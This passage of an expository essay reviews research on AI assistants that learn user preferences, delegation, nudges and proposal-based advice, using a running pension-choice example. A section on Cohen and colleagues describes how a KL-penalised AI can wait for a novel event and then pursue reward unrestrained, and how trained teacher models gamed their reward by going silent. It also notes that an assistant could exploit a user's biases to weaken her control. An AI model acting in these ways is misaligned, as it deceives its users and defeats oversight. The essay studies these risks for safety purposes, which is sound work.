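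Kosoy also disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* proposes a way to infer an agent's utility function, a numerical description of its goal, from its policy. A reader questioned a conjecture about how uniquely the policy determines that function. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because if an agent never takes some action, we can change the value of what would follow it without changing the agent's behaviour. The protocol above relies less on such inferences because it asks the user for reports, but those reports must be accurate in the short term.

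### When the assistant learns the wrong user

The limit on harm also assumes that the AI knows what the user would do. If the AI estimates that she would take the harmful action 3 per cent of the time when the true rate is 1 per cent, drawing five samples could make that action 14 per cent likely.

A related method is common in training language models. Developers reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from a base policy, which is a model trained to predict what people write. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

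KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) log [π(a) / β(a)],

where π is the new policy and β the base policy. It is the average amount of evidence that the new policy's actions give an observer that they didn't come from the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Making something certain that had a probability of p costs log(1/p) nats, so 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Choosing from the best-rated fifth of someone's behaviour costs at most 1.6 nats.

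*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty can fail. If a trusted person never takes some action, any policy that takes it is infinitely far from hers. But a model of her may give the action a small probability because it hasn't learned enough to rule it out. The AI can then take the action as often as the model predicts without incurring a penalty.

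Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts ruthless pursuit of the AI's reward. If the variant takes 20 more bits to write down, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. This ratio stays the same until the event, because the two explanations have made the same predictions. An AI with a budget of around 20 bits, or 14 nats, can therefore wait for the event and then pursue its reward almost without restraint, even if the person would never behave like that.

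More data about the person helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but the length of the description of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training a language model to play a teacher, with another copy of the model playing the student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Some teachers had a budget of 10 nats for the whole conversation, and others had 20.

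The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable way to score. The first few replies used most of the teacher's budget, and staying silent after that used little more. Teachers with a budget of 20 nats established this pattern more successfully than those with 10. Empty replies were no less frequent in longer conversations, and with the larger budget they were more frequent. A language model acting as judge preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent.

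The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who says, for example, that they didn't want to be a bother. So the trained teachers were probably much further from real teachers than from the model of real teachers. The experiment shows that staying close to a learned model can allow behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and the language model isn't an ideal learner.

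Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model that gives each action its lowest probability under any plausible explanation. Suppose one explanation says that Ana picks her three plans with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and another says 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The cautious model uses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that a system imitating her asks her what to do. If one of the plausible explanations is correct, the cautious model never overstates the chance of a harmful action, and a policy that is close to the model is at least as close to the real person. The system also asks for help less often over time.

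Nobody yet knows how to compute this model for a realistic system, so the researchers couldn't test it. They also accept that keeping an AI close to human behaviour limits how far it can outperform people.

### Choosing an agent with different goals

In Kosoy's protocol, the AI decides when to take over. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand over a decision. People often delegate to agents who don't share all their goals, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its goals match the person's, and its reach, meaning which options and decisions are open to it.

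A person must trust an agent a great deal to hand over every possible decision to it. When the agent shares her goals, she must be willing to adopt its expectations. For example, if she learns that it expects an investment to be worth at least 50, she must expect at least 50 too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when its goals may differ from hers, she must also come to share its preferences between any two actions once she learns what it believes and wants.

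Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a person thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and must accept or refuse a bet on it at odds she doesn't yet know. Her agent always reports a 60 or 40 per cent chance of rain, and she believes it is underconfident and that an estimate of 60 means rain is certain. If it reports 60, she would want to accept some bets it refuses. She should still let it decide, because whatever the odds, it does at least as well on average as she would without its information.

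An agent with greater reach can be worth choosing even if it knows no more than the person does. In the paper's example, Alice can face any of three boxes, and Bob can face any of those three or two others. Each agent is equally likely to face any of its possible boxes, and all the payoffs within a box are equally likely. Both know the possible payoffs and open a box if its average payoff isn't negative.

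| Box | Possible payoffs | Opened? | Average result | Who can face it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Yes | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Yes | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | No | 0 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 5 | Bob |

Herrmann and colleagues score Alice and Bob separately by adding up the losses from wrong decisions, including missed winnings, and subtracting the gains from correct ones. Lower scores are better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should let him act for her, even if he charges a fee smaller than the difference between their scores.

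The difference in scores overstates how much Bob's help is worth to Alice, because the score counts missed winnings as a loss, while Alice just gets nothing when she leaves a box closed. The scores differ by 1.46, but her average result is 0.67 alone and 1.9 with Bob, so she benefits only if his fee is below 1.23. If she paid him 1.40, she would end up with 0.50, less than she would have got alone.

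Reach can outweigh bad intentions. Suppose an adviser can offer Ana only two plans, worth 110 and 90 to her, and picks the worse one to earn a commission. She still gets 90, more than the 69 she would get alone. An adviser with access to fraudulent plans could do her far more harm than one without.

Herrmann and colleagues, like Kosoy, judge the result by the person's own beliefs, but they let gains cancel losses. If an agent is equally likely to gain a person 20 points or lose her 10, she should let it decide, because she gains 5 points on average. Kosoy's condition would forbid an AI from taking over at these odds if its tolerance were smaller than the possible 10-point loss. This stricter rule makes more sense for an AI that takes control on its own initiative, while a person who knows the odds may reasonably accept them for herself.

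The delegation model also assumes that a person acting alone always chooses the best option by her own beliefs. Ana often doesn't, so the model would overstate what she can achieve alone and understate the case for getting help. The paper suggests that people could learn from repeated trials whether to delegate, but that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It would be safer for Ana to try this with her lunches than with her pension.

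## Nudges: counting the effort of deciding

Most of the scores so far leave out the effort of deciding. The assistant's explanation raised the average value of Ana's choice from 69 to 80. Suppose that the time and attention she spends take 5 points off that value when she decides alone, and 20 when she follows the explanation. She then ends up with 64 alone and 60 with help, so the assistant has improved her choice but left her worse off. The explanation would have left her better off only if following it had taken off less than 16 points.

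*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) uses a score of this kind to design nudges. *Nudging* (Beshears and Kosowsky, 2020) describes a nudge as changing the environment in which people decide without changing their options or financial incentives. For example, a pension scheme might enrol new employees unless they opt out.

### Paying for each look

In the model, a person starts with uncertain beliefs about her options. She can look something up, which costs her something but makes her beliefs more accurate, or she can stop and take whichever option then seems best. A look might mean reading a table of charges or imagining life on a smaller income. The score for the whole process is

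Net value = E[U(a) − Σ_t c_t],

where a is the option she ends up with, U(a) is its true value to her, and c_t is the cost of her t-th look.

Suppose Ana is about to take the second of two plans, which she knows is worth 70. She thinks the first is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. If she checks the first plan, she will switch to it if it is worth 100 and otherwise keep the second, for an average of 85. Checking raises her average by 15, so she should skip it if the effort takes away 18. An assistant that puts the key figures on one page might reduce that effort to 8. Ana then checks, finds that the first plan is worth 100, and ends up with 92 after subtracting the effort, instead of 70.

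Callaway and colleagues assume that people decide about every look in this way, by asking whether it would be worth the effort if they had to choose right after it. Someone who follows this rule stops too early when two facts are useful only together. But the rule is easy to compute, and in the kind of task they study it predicts behaviour nearly as well as the best possible strategy does. Their nudges reduce the effort some looks take, and a computer searches for the reductions that lead to the best result.

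Someone still has to define the best result. Callaway and colleagues list three possible aims, which can conflict: making a particular choice more likely, raising the value of the choice, and raising its value minus the effort of deciding. Suppose the assistant can preselect a plan for Ana. Considering that plan takes effort worth 1 point. She accepts it 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise she goes on to choose as usual.

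| What the assistant does | Chance of the best plan | Value of choice | Cost of deciding | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 69 | 5 | 64 |
| Explains the plans | 50% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Preselects the first plan | 72% | 87.6 | 3 | 84.6 |
| Preselects the second plan | 12% | 69.6 | 3 | 66.6 |
| Preselects the third plan | 12% | 39.6 | 3 | 36.6 |

Explaining scores higher than preselecting the second plan if we count only the value of Ana's choice, but lower on net value, which also subtracts the effort of deciding. A pension provider that earns most from the third plan could use the same method to sell it. Preselecting that plan raises Ana's chance of choosing it from 20 to 68 per cent.

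### When thinking isn't free

An ideal maximiser who could think without effort would get 100 from this decision, 36 more than Ana nets alone. Suppose her best strategy is to read only the summary of each plan, which takes effort worth 8 points and raises the average value of her choice to 75, for a net value of 67. Then 33 of the 36 points are an unavoidable result of her limited time and attention, and only 3 come from using them badly. An evaluator who compared her with the ideal maximiser would count all 36 as mistakes.

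To use the more realistic baseline, the evaluator needs a figure for effort. If Ana skips an explanation that would improve her choice by 11 points, she may have judged correctly that the effort of reading it would outweigh the gain, or she may have wrongly expected it to be useless. An evaluator who picks whatever effort figure makes her behaviour sensible will never find a mistake, just as some planner-reward pairs made all her choices look flawless. Callaway and colleagues accept that using their method outside the laboratory means inferring people's decision processes from behaviour. They suggest that even a very simple model might be good enough to produce helpful nudges.

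Scoring one decision at a time also undervalues teaching. If Ana remembers the explanation next year and can choose equally well with 5 points of effort, she gains 11 points that year, which more than makes up for the 4 she lost. Callaway and colleagues leave interventions that give people new ways of deciding, sometimes called boosts, to future research.

### Making the right facts cheaper

They tested their method with a lottery game. Players chose among six options, and a machine then drew one of 100 balls in three colours. Each option paid a different amount for each colour. Players knew how many balls there were of each colour, but many of the payoffs were hidden. Revealing a payoff took up to four clicks, and each click cost one point, which was worth real money.

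The researchers could reduce these costs by up to 6 points per game, compared with an average of 36 points for revealing everything. In half the games, a computer chose the reductions that the model predicted would most increase net value. In the other half, it reduced three randomly chosen costs by 2 points each. The researchers recruited 150 people online, excluded those who failed an attention check, and analysed 19 games per person.

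| Average points per game | Random reductions | Optimal reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the chosen option | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Of the 8.11 points gained, 7.60 came from better choices and 0.51 from less effort spent deciding. The stakes were low, since 10 points were worth one cent.

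The experiment compared the nudges with random help, so it doesn't show how much they improved on no help. The computer also had access to the hidden payoffs when it chose which ones people could reveal for fewer points. An assistant with that information could have named the best option. In Ana's case, an assistant without it might have reduced the points she needed to reveal the first plan's value. She would then have spent 8 points, found that the plan was worth only 20, and still taken the second one.

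### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

The same researchers later tested more familiar nudges in a game about baskets of prizes. Each type of prize was worth a certain number of points, and players paid to see how many of each type a basket contained. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) describe the games, which they adapted for AI models, in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*.

- For defaults, each person played 32 games with two or five baskets, at 2 points per look. In half the games, they could accept or decline the basket with the most prizes before looking at anything.
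- For suggestions, each person played 30 games, again at 2 points per look. In 20 of them, the game suggested one of six baskets, either at the start or after the player had chosen, and revealed its largest number of prizes for free. The suggestion was random or, when it came late, a newly added basket.
- For highlighting, each person played 28 games with five baskets and three types of prize. In half of them, looks at one randomly chosen type cost 1 point instead of 3.

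The table shows the human results from *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026). Cherep and colleagues sampled 300 to 340 games per experiment for their comparison with AI.

| Nudge | What people did | Net points without nudge | Net points with nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Chose the default basket 88% of the time, against 51% when it had no label | 161 | 175 |
| Early suggestion | Chose the suggested basket 35% of the time | 171 | 171 |
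| Late suggestion | Chose the suggested basket 25% of the time | 171 | 174 |
| Highlighting | Looked first at the highlighted prize 94% of the time when it was the most valuable, 57% when it wasn't | 168 | 175 |

The default helped because the basket with the most prizes is often a good one. Random play earns 150 points on average and optimal play about 184. The default moved people from about a third of the way between those scores to about three quarters. Accepting it can also be a sensible way to save effort. *Choosing to search* (Chadd et al., 2025) points out that when there is a default, only people who expect searching to be worthwhile will look for something better. It adds that people may also experience other options as gains or losses compared with the default, which could keep them from switching when they should.

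People chose the suggested basket more often than the 17 per cent expected from random choice among six baskets, but they earned about the same as without a suggestion. An evaluator who measured only how often people followed the nudge would have called the nudge a success.

Highlighting gained people 7 points, though some of that came from the lower price of looking. Someone who looked three times at the discounted prize would have saved 6 points without choosing any better. Lowering the price isn't a nudge by Beshears and Kosowsky's definition, because it changes a financial incentive, but here the price stands in for mental effort, which researchers can't set directly.

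A final experiment held the amount of free information constant. Each of the 30 games had five baskets and five types of prize, and the computer revealed six numbers at the start. When it chose all six at random, people earned 163 points. When it replaced three with the most extreme numbers, they earned 170, and when it replaced three with those that the model predicted would help most, they earned 175. This is better evidence for the model than the lottery game provided, because the optimal nudge, which used the model's predictions, also beat the reasonable rule of thumb of revealing extreme numbers.

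An assistant that chooses for Ana may also be open to nudges. When Cherep and colleagues gave these games to 14 AI models, several, including GPT-4o, accepted the default every time. Models with stronger reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, accepted it about as often as people did. Nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 points when a default was on offer, so an evaluator who looked only at earnings couldn't have distinguished the models that weighed the default from those that would accept anything. The difference showed when the suggestions were random, and most models then earned less than people.

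### One default for many people

The players in these games all want points, but employees in a pension scheme differ in what they want. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which automatic enrolment raised participation in American retirement plans from 49 to 86 per cent of new hires. That is a large effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show how many employees were better off.

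Goldin (2016), in *Which Way to Nudge?*, discusses how to identify people's preferences when their choices depend on how the options are presented. One approach, which he developed with Daniel Reck, starts with the people who would make the same choice under either default. If the two groups of new hires were alike and automatic enrolment discouraged nobody from joining, 49 per cent would join under either default and 14 per cent would stay out under either. Of these consistent choosers, 78 per cent want to join.

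The other 37 per cent of employees do whatever the default is. If they have the same preferences as the consistent choosers, automatic enrolment gives about 92 per cent of all employees what they want, compared with 71 per cent when people have to sign up. It also saves effort, because 14 per cent have to fill in a form instead of 49 per cent. But people who follow defaults may differ from those who don't; for example, they might have less money to spare. If fewer than half of them want to join, automatic enrolment gives fewer people what they want than requiring people to sign up does.

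A nudge's average effect can also hide whose behaviour changed. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) show in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that a nudge's benefit depends partly on how it changes the spread of people's errors. Suppose half of a drink's buyers overrate it by £2 and the other half judge it correctly. A warning label that lowers everyone's estimate by £1 makes the average error zero, but half the buyers still overrate the drink by £1 and the other half now underrate it by £1. A label that lowers only the mistaken estimates, by £2, has the same average effect and leaves no errors.

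*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that a nudge makes people more likely to choose one option, even if it doesn't suit them. According to the paper, this makes it doubtful that anyone can judge the effect of nudges on welfare without considering the context.

### Better off by whose judgement?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudges in a 2008 book. They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Automatic enrolment in retirement plans has some support by this standard. Callaway and colleagues cite a study in which 68 per cent of participants in American workplace plans thought they were saving too little.

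The standard is harder to apply when the nudge affects the judgement. If the assistant preselects the first plan, Ana may later say she is glad to have the larger pension. If it preselects the second, she may say she is glad to have more money in her sixties. Sunstein acknowledged this problem in a 2018 reply to the economist Robert Sugden. He said the standard works well when people already have clear preferences, or when they want help with self-control. He accepted that designers can't use it to choose between nudges when people would be content with the result of any of them.

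Economists used to avoid the problem by assuming that people's preferences are consistent. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) describes how behavioural economists began in the early 2000s to ask what welfare and policy should mean without that assumption. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an answer that relies only on people's choices. They separate the options from the frame, which consists of features, such as the order of a list, that can affect what people choose but shouldn't matter to an evaluator. One option is unambiguously better than another if, in every frame, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

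Suppose Ana chooses the second plan when shown the payments for the first ten years and the first plan when shown lifetime totals, but never chooses the third when either of the others is available. The first and second plans are then both unambiguously better than the third, but neither is unambiguously better than the other. An assistant that moves her from the third plan to either of the others has helped her, but the criterion doesn't determine whether moving her from the second to the first helps.

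This also makes it difficult to subtract the effort of deciding. Switching from the second plan to the first loses her 25 points by the ten-year figures and gains her 30 by the lifetime figures. Bernheim and Rangel's method can give this range but not a single number, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether the switch was worth 15 points of extra effort.

One objection is that "never" is a hard requirement to meet. In our original example, Ana sometimes picks each of the three plans, so if we count all those choices, no plan is unambiguously better than any other. Bernheim and Rangel allow evaluators to discard choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. If Ana thought the ten-year table covered her whole retirement, we could ignore what she chose after reading it, and the first plan would rank highest. But the evaluator then has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding,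 which brings back the problem of telling preferences from mistakes.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden questioned this whole approach in 2016. In their view, behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the agent wants by removing the shell's effects. But psychology gives little reason to think that such an agent exists.

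They imagine someone with unlimited powers of reasoning in a cafeteria that sometimes displays cake more prominently than fruit. He may want the cake more when it catches his eye. He has all the facts and has made no error of logic, so there is nothing to correct. Similarly, Ana might understand every payment and want the second plan when she thinks about travelling at 65, but the first when she thinks about needing care at 90. If neither thought is a mistake, the values of 100, 70 and 20 describe her in only one frame of mind. An evaluator would then have to choose a frame of mind for her before calculating regret or gain.

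The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct evident errors without believing in an inner rational agent. If Ana thinks a plan charges 0.1 per cent a year when it charges 1 per cent, an assistant can correct her without knowing how she would rank every plan in every mood. I find this a convincing defence of correcting false beliefs, but it gives less support to preselecting a plan for her, which requires a view about which plan she should have. It also leaves open how much of her time the assistant should spend on the correction.

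The basket games avoid this dispute because players earn points. The games are good evidence that the model predicts how people search when they know what they want, but they can't show that Ana already has a fixed ranking of pension plans.

### Judging by opportunity

Sugden proposes an alternative that doesn't require judging which outcome is best for a person. In work leading up to and including his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might want and be willing to pay for, even if their wants change from one moment to the next. He holds Ana responsible for all her choices, including inconsistent ones. Like the empowerment measures, his approach counts options as a benefit to her without requiring knowledge of her goals.

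By this standard, an assistant that removes the third plan takes something from Ana, but one that explains the plans or preselects one does not, provided she can easily choose another. This is a serious limitation for scoring assistants, because the standard rates preselecting the first plan and preselecting the third equally, although their net values to Ana are 84.6 and 36.6 if she has the goals we first gave her. Sugden could reply that his standard is meant for people looking for arrangements they could all accept, not for a planner who decides what is good for them, and that Ana can choose another adviser if she dislikes this one's suggestions.

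Some people want fewer options. Ana might ask for a pension that she can't touch until she is 60 because she expects to be tempted to spend it. Sugden doubts that such wishes are as common as many behavioural economists suppose. But if Ana does want this, it isn't obvious why her later wish to spend the money should count as much as her earlier wish to lock it away.

More options can also take more effort to consider. Suppose 20 more plans raise the average value of Ana's choice by 2 points, but the extra effort of choosing takes away 6. She is 4 points worse off despite having more options. A shortlist would solve this if she could ignore the other plans without effort, but whoever draws up the shortlist would be nudging her.

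Callaway and colleagues suggest that people could control how others nudge them, because their method requires the designer to state the aim of a nudge. Ana might ask for help that makes deciding easier without pushing her towards any particular plan, or she might accept a push towards the largest pension. Choosing the aim would give her a say without requiring anyone to find her inner rational self. But if her answer depended on which aim the assistant listed first, the evaluator would need a reason to trust one answer over the other.

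## Advice and proposals the user must judge

An assistant can also make an open suggestion, which Ana can accept or turn down. Because she has the final say, a bad suggestion should do less harm than a bad takeover. The difference depends on how well she judges suggestions, and judging them takes effort.

### Advising a stranger

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski describe an assistant that doesn't initially know what a person wants or which biases she has. It can only ask whether she has considered a particular action.

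Their simulated person decides in two steps. She first picks an option herself, in a noisily rational way. She then compares her pick, a, with the suggestion, a′, and switches with probability

P(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂[Q(a′) − Q(a)])),

where Q is the value she sees in an option, mistakes included, and β₂ is how reliably she compares two options. It has its own symbol because comparing two options is easier than finding a good one among many.

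Suppose Ana first picks among her three pension plans in her usual proportions and then compares with β₂ = 0.05. When comparing, she may see either the plans' true values (100, 70 and 20) or only the first ten years of payments (40, 65 and 20). The table shows the average true value to her.

| What the assistant does | Ana compares true values | Ana compares ten-year values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 69 |
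| Suggests the first plan | 97 | 84 |
| Suggests the third plan | 67 | 60 |
| Signs her up for the first plan | 100 | 100 |
| Signs her up for the third plan | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the assistant picks the first plan when it is right and the third when it is wrong. If Ana compares true values, taking over is better than advising only when the assistant is right more than 94 per cent of the time. If she is short-sighted, the threshold is 72 per cent.

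The assistant keeps a probability for each combination of goals and biases the person might have, and updates these probabilities after each of her responses. To choose its next suggestion, it repeatedly samples a combination according to these probabilities and simulates how a person with those goals and biases would respond to a series of suggestions. The simulations account for what the assistant would learn from each response. It would learn nothing about her goals or biases from a suggestion that every kind of person would accept.

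### A day trip and a stockroom

De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant on simulated people planning a day trip. Each person had her own interests and tolerance for entrance fees, and chose from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The researchers compared the value of the trip after a given number of actions or answers from the person, because her effort was the limited resource.

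From 18 interactions onward, people with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than people working alone. They also did better than people whose assistant learned their goals by watching them or asking questions, then planned the trip itself. A hybrid assistant that could both advise and change the trip directly beat all of these alternatives from 8 interactions onward.

The hybrid did better partly because it could bypass people's refusals. In a variant where nobody had the anchoring bias, letting the assistant make changes itself had no significant benefit. But a real tourist's refusal, like risk aversion, might reflect a preference rather than a mistake, for example if she hates walking.

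In the other test, a simulated shopkeeper managed stock by deciding how much of each of three products to make in each of 50 periods. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out lost future business. She planned with a single figure for demand, which was too high if she was an optimist and too low if she was a pessimist. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs, along with the gain over working alone, which we added.

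| Assistance | Reward | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 123.7 | 0 |
| Advice | 185.5 | +61.8 |
| Advice and direct action | 175.0 | +51.3 |
| Watches for 10 periods, then takes over | 165.6 | +41.9 |
| Takes over, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 | +39.4 |
| Knows her goals and takes over | 187.6 | +63.9 |

Advice achieved 97 per cent of the gain available to an assistant that knew the shopkeeper's goals, but she had to make all 50 decisions. With the assistant that watched and then took over, she made only 10. The 40 extra decisions gained her 19.9 points, so if the effort of each one outweighs about half a point, she should let the assistant take over. Limiting how much she took part also shifted the ranking towards automation, and with very little input from her, it was best to automate from the start.

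Assistants that inferred people's biases also did better than versions that assumed everyone had the same bias. But the simulated people followed the same model of behaviour that the assistant used, apart from details the assistant had to infer. De Peuter and Kaski tested what happens when the assistant assumes the wrong range of goals, but not what happens when its model of behaviour is wrong. They warn that some biases may lead people to follow bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of someone could exploit her biases to weaken her control.

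### What it costs to think

De Peuter and Kaski assume that considering a suggestion takes little effort. That is reasonable for a question like "have you considered the first plan?" but not for a rewrite of a 40-page contract. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Yifan Zhu, Sammie Katt and Kaski study an assistant that must account for how hard its proposals are to check. They call this problem proposal-based sequential assistance (ProSE).

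ProSE builds on the information-cost model of bounded rationality, which we met earlier in outline: a person pays for moving away from her habitual probabilities. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write what she maximises as

F(p) = Σ_a p(a) U(a) − (1/κ) Σ_a p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where q(a) is her habitual probability of choosing option a, p(a) her probability after thinking, and U(a) the option's value. The second sum is the KL divergence, which we met as a penalty on AI systems that stray from a base policy. A larger κ makes thinking cheaper.

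The logarithm comes from treating thought as a search. Suppose a person inspects options at random until she finds one that is good enough. If one option in eight will do, she inspects eight on average. Ortega and colleagues require the effort of successive steps to add up, so narrowing the options to a half and then to a quarter of that half must count as the same effort as narrowing them to an eighth at once. They also require effort to vary smoothly and to be higher for rarer targets. Only a logarithm meets all these conditions, so a search that takes 64 inspections counts as twice as much effort as one that takes 8.

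The best probabilities under this cost are

p(a) = q(a) exp(κU(a)) / Σ_b q(b) exp(κU(b)).

When κ is near 0, the person follows her habits, and as κ grows without limit, she always takes the best option. If her habits favour no option, the formula is the same as the one for noisy rationality, with κ in place of β.

Unlike noisy rationality, this model can describe Ana's choices, because it allows her habits to favor some plans over others. With κ = 0.02 and habitual probabilities of 0.14, 0.41 and 0.45, it exactly matches how often she picks each of the three plans. Her habits alone would get her about 52 points. Thinking raises that to 69, but the model deducts 8.5 for that effort, which leaves a net value of about 60.5. Other combinations of habits and κ would fit her choices equally well.

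### From thinking costs to acceptance

When an assistant makes a proposal, the person in ProSE can only accept it or reject it. Dividing the formula for acceptance by the formula for rejection gives

P(accept) / P(reject) = [q(accept) / q(reject)] × exp(κΔV),

where ΔV is the value of the proposed state minus the value of the current one. Zhu and colleagues then assume that the habitual odds of acceptance fall as the proposal moves further from the current state:

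log [q(accept) / q(reject)] = −κρ g(d).

Here d is the distance, g turns distance into difficulty, and ρ is how strongly difficulty counts against a proposal for this person. Combining the two equations gives

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])).

The chance of acceptance therefore rises with the value gained and falls with distance. The information-cost model gives the shape of this curve, but the distance penalty is a separate assumption. Zhu and colleagues base it on evidence that people resist larger changes more strongly and find complex ones harder to evaluate.

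In their example, a proposal at distance t gains the person t points, the penalty is 0.5t², and κ is 1. The gain and penalty are equal at distance 2, where she is as likely to accept the proposal as to reject it. We added a more patient person, with ρ = 0.3, for comparison.

| Distance and gain | Accepted if ρ = 0.5 | Average gain if ρ = 0.5 | Accepted if ρ = 0.3 | Information about ρ, near ρ = 0.5 |
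|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 67% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 69% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.55 | 57% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 | 31% | 4.5 |

The first person usually rejects the proposal worth 3 points, so on average she gains less from it than from the proposal worth 1. An evaluator who graded proposals only by quality would wrongly rank the 3-point proposal higher.

### Why a likely rejection can teach the most

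The last column shows Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the response is to a small change in ρ. In this model it is

I(t) = κ² g(t)² P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of acceptance. Both factors matter. Near the current state, g is small and patience makes almost no difference, so everyone responds alike. Very far away, almost everyone rejects, and the assistant again learns little.

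The product P(1 − P) is greatest at the even point, where the response is hardest to predict. Moving slightly further out barely reduces this product, while g² is still rising, so the information keeps increasing beyond the even point. In the example, it peaks at a distance of about 3.03, where the person accepts only 17 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak always lies on the side where rejection is more likely than acceptance, provided that difficulty keeps growing and eventually outpaces the value gained.

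Suppose the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be helping either of the two people in the table. If the person rejects a proposal at distance 3, the chance that she is the less patient one rises from 50 to 66 per cent. A rejection at distance 1 raises it only to 53 per cent. But for the less patient person, the average gain from a proposal at distance 3 is almost half a point lower than at distance 2, so the larger proposal is worth making only if the assistant can use what it learns to improve later ones. It also learns about her patience, which may not be what it most needs to know.

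### Simulated proposals

The planner PROSE-PLAN looks two proposals ahead. For each possible proposal, it simulates an acceptance and a rejection, updates its beliefs in each case, and finds the best next proposal.

One test used a map with a short corridor leading to four branches. A simulated person wanted to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant didn't know which. It had five proposals, each naming a place for her to move to. She moved if she accepted and otherwise stayed put. The table shows averages over 200 runs in which distant proposals were hard to check.

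| Assistant | Reached the goal | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes at random | 9.5% | 3.51 |
| Ignores how hard proposals are to check | 0% | 1.29 |
| Looks one proposal ahead | 21.5% | 2.84 |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 5.62 |
| Looks two ahead but ignores what it will learn | 76.5% | 7.60 |
| Looks two ahead and knows the person | 99.0% | 9.41 |

The planner that looked one proposal ahead kept proposing the far end of a branch, six steps away, and the person rejected nearly all of its first four proposals. PROSE-PLAN's first proposal was four steps away. Its fourth was about two steps away, and the person accepted it 66 per cent of the time. When proposals were easier to check, PROSE-PLAN did no better than the simpler planners.

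The planner in the fifth row beat PROSE-PLAN by 25 percentage points, which fits poorly with the paper's argument. It also learned from each real response, but it didn't consider future learning when choosing a proposal. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals already revealed enough about the person in this task. That explains why planning to learn didn't help, but not why PROSE-PLAN did so much worse. One possible reason is that it looks only two proposals ahead and can misjudge a game of five.

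An ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes, compared PROSE-PLAN with a planner that ignored future learning. The game allowed only two proposals and had two possible goals, each with a stepping stone on the way. The right goal was worth 5 to the person and the wrong one 4, while the right stepping stone was worth 1 and the wrong one −3. PROSE-PLAN always proposed a stepping stone first, and the person ended at the right goal in 81.5 per cent of runs. The other planner always proposed a goal straight away, and the person ended at the right goal in 55.5 per cent.

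This is good evidence that planning to learn can help, but the benefit is smaller than the difference in success rates suggests. The average final value rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one. The stepping stone also gives the person more to check, since the other planner often finishes after one proposal. We calculate from the acceptance formula that the advantage disappears if we subtract more than about 0.4 points for her effort on each check.

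Neither game shows whether the person would have done better alone, because she could move only by accepting a proposal. The simulated people also behaved as the assistant's model predicted, as in the day-trip and stock experiments.

### Acceptance rate as a score

The share of an assistant's proposals that people accept is easy to measure but can be a misleading score. In the two-proposal game, the person accepts about 92 per cent of first proposals from the planner that goes straight for a goal and only about 33 per cent of PROSE-PLAN's, according to the acceptance formula. PROSE-PLAN still gets her to the right place more often, because it can infer which goal she wants when she rejects a stepping stone.

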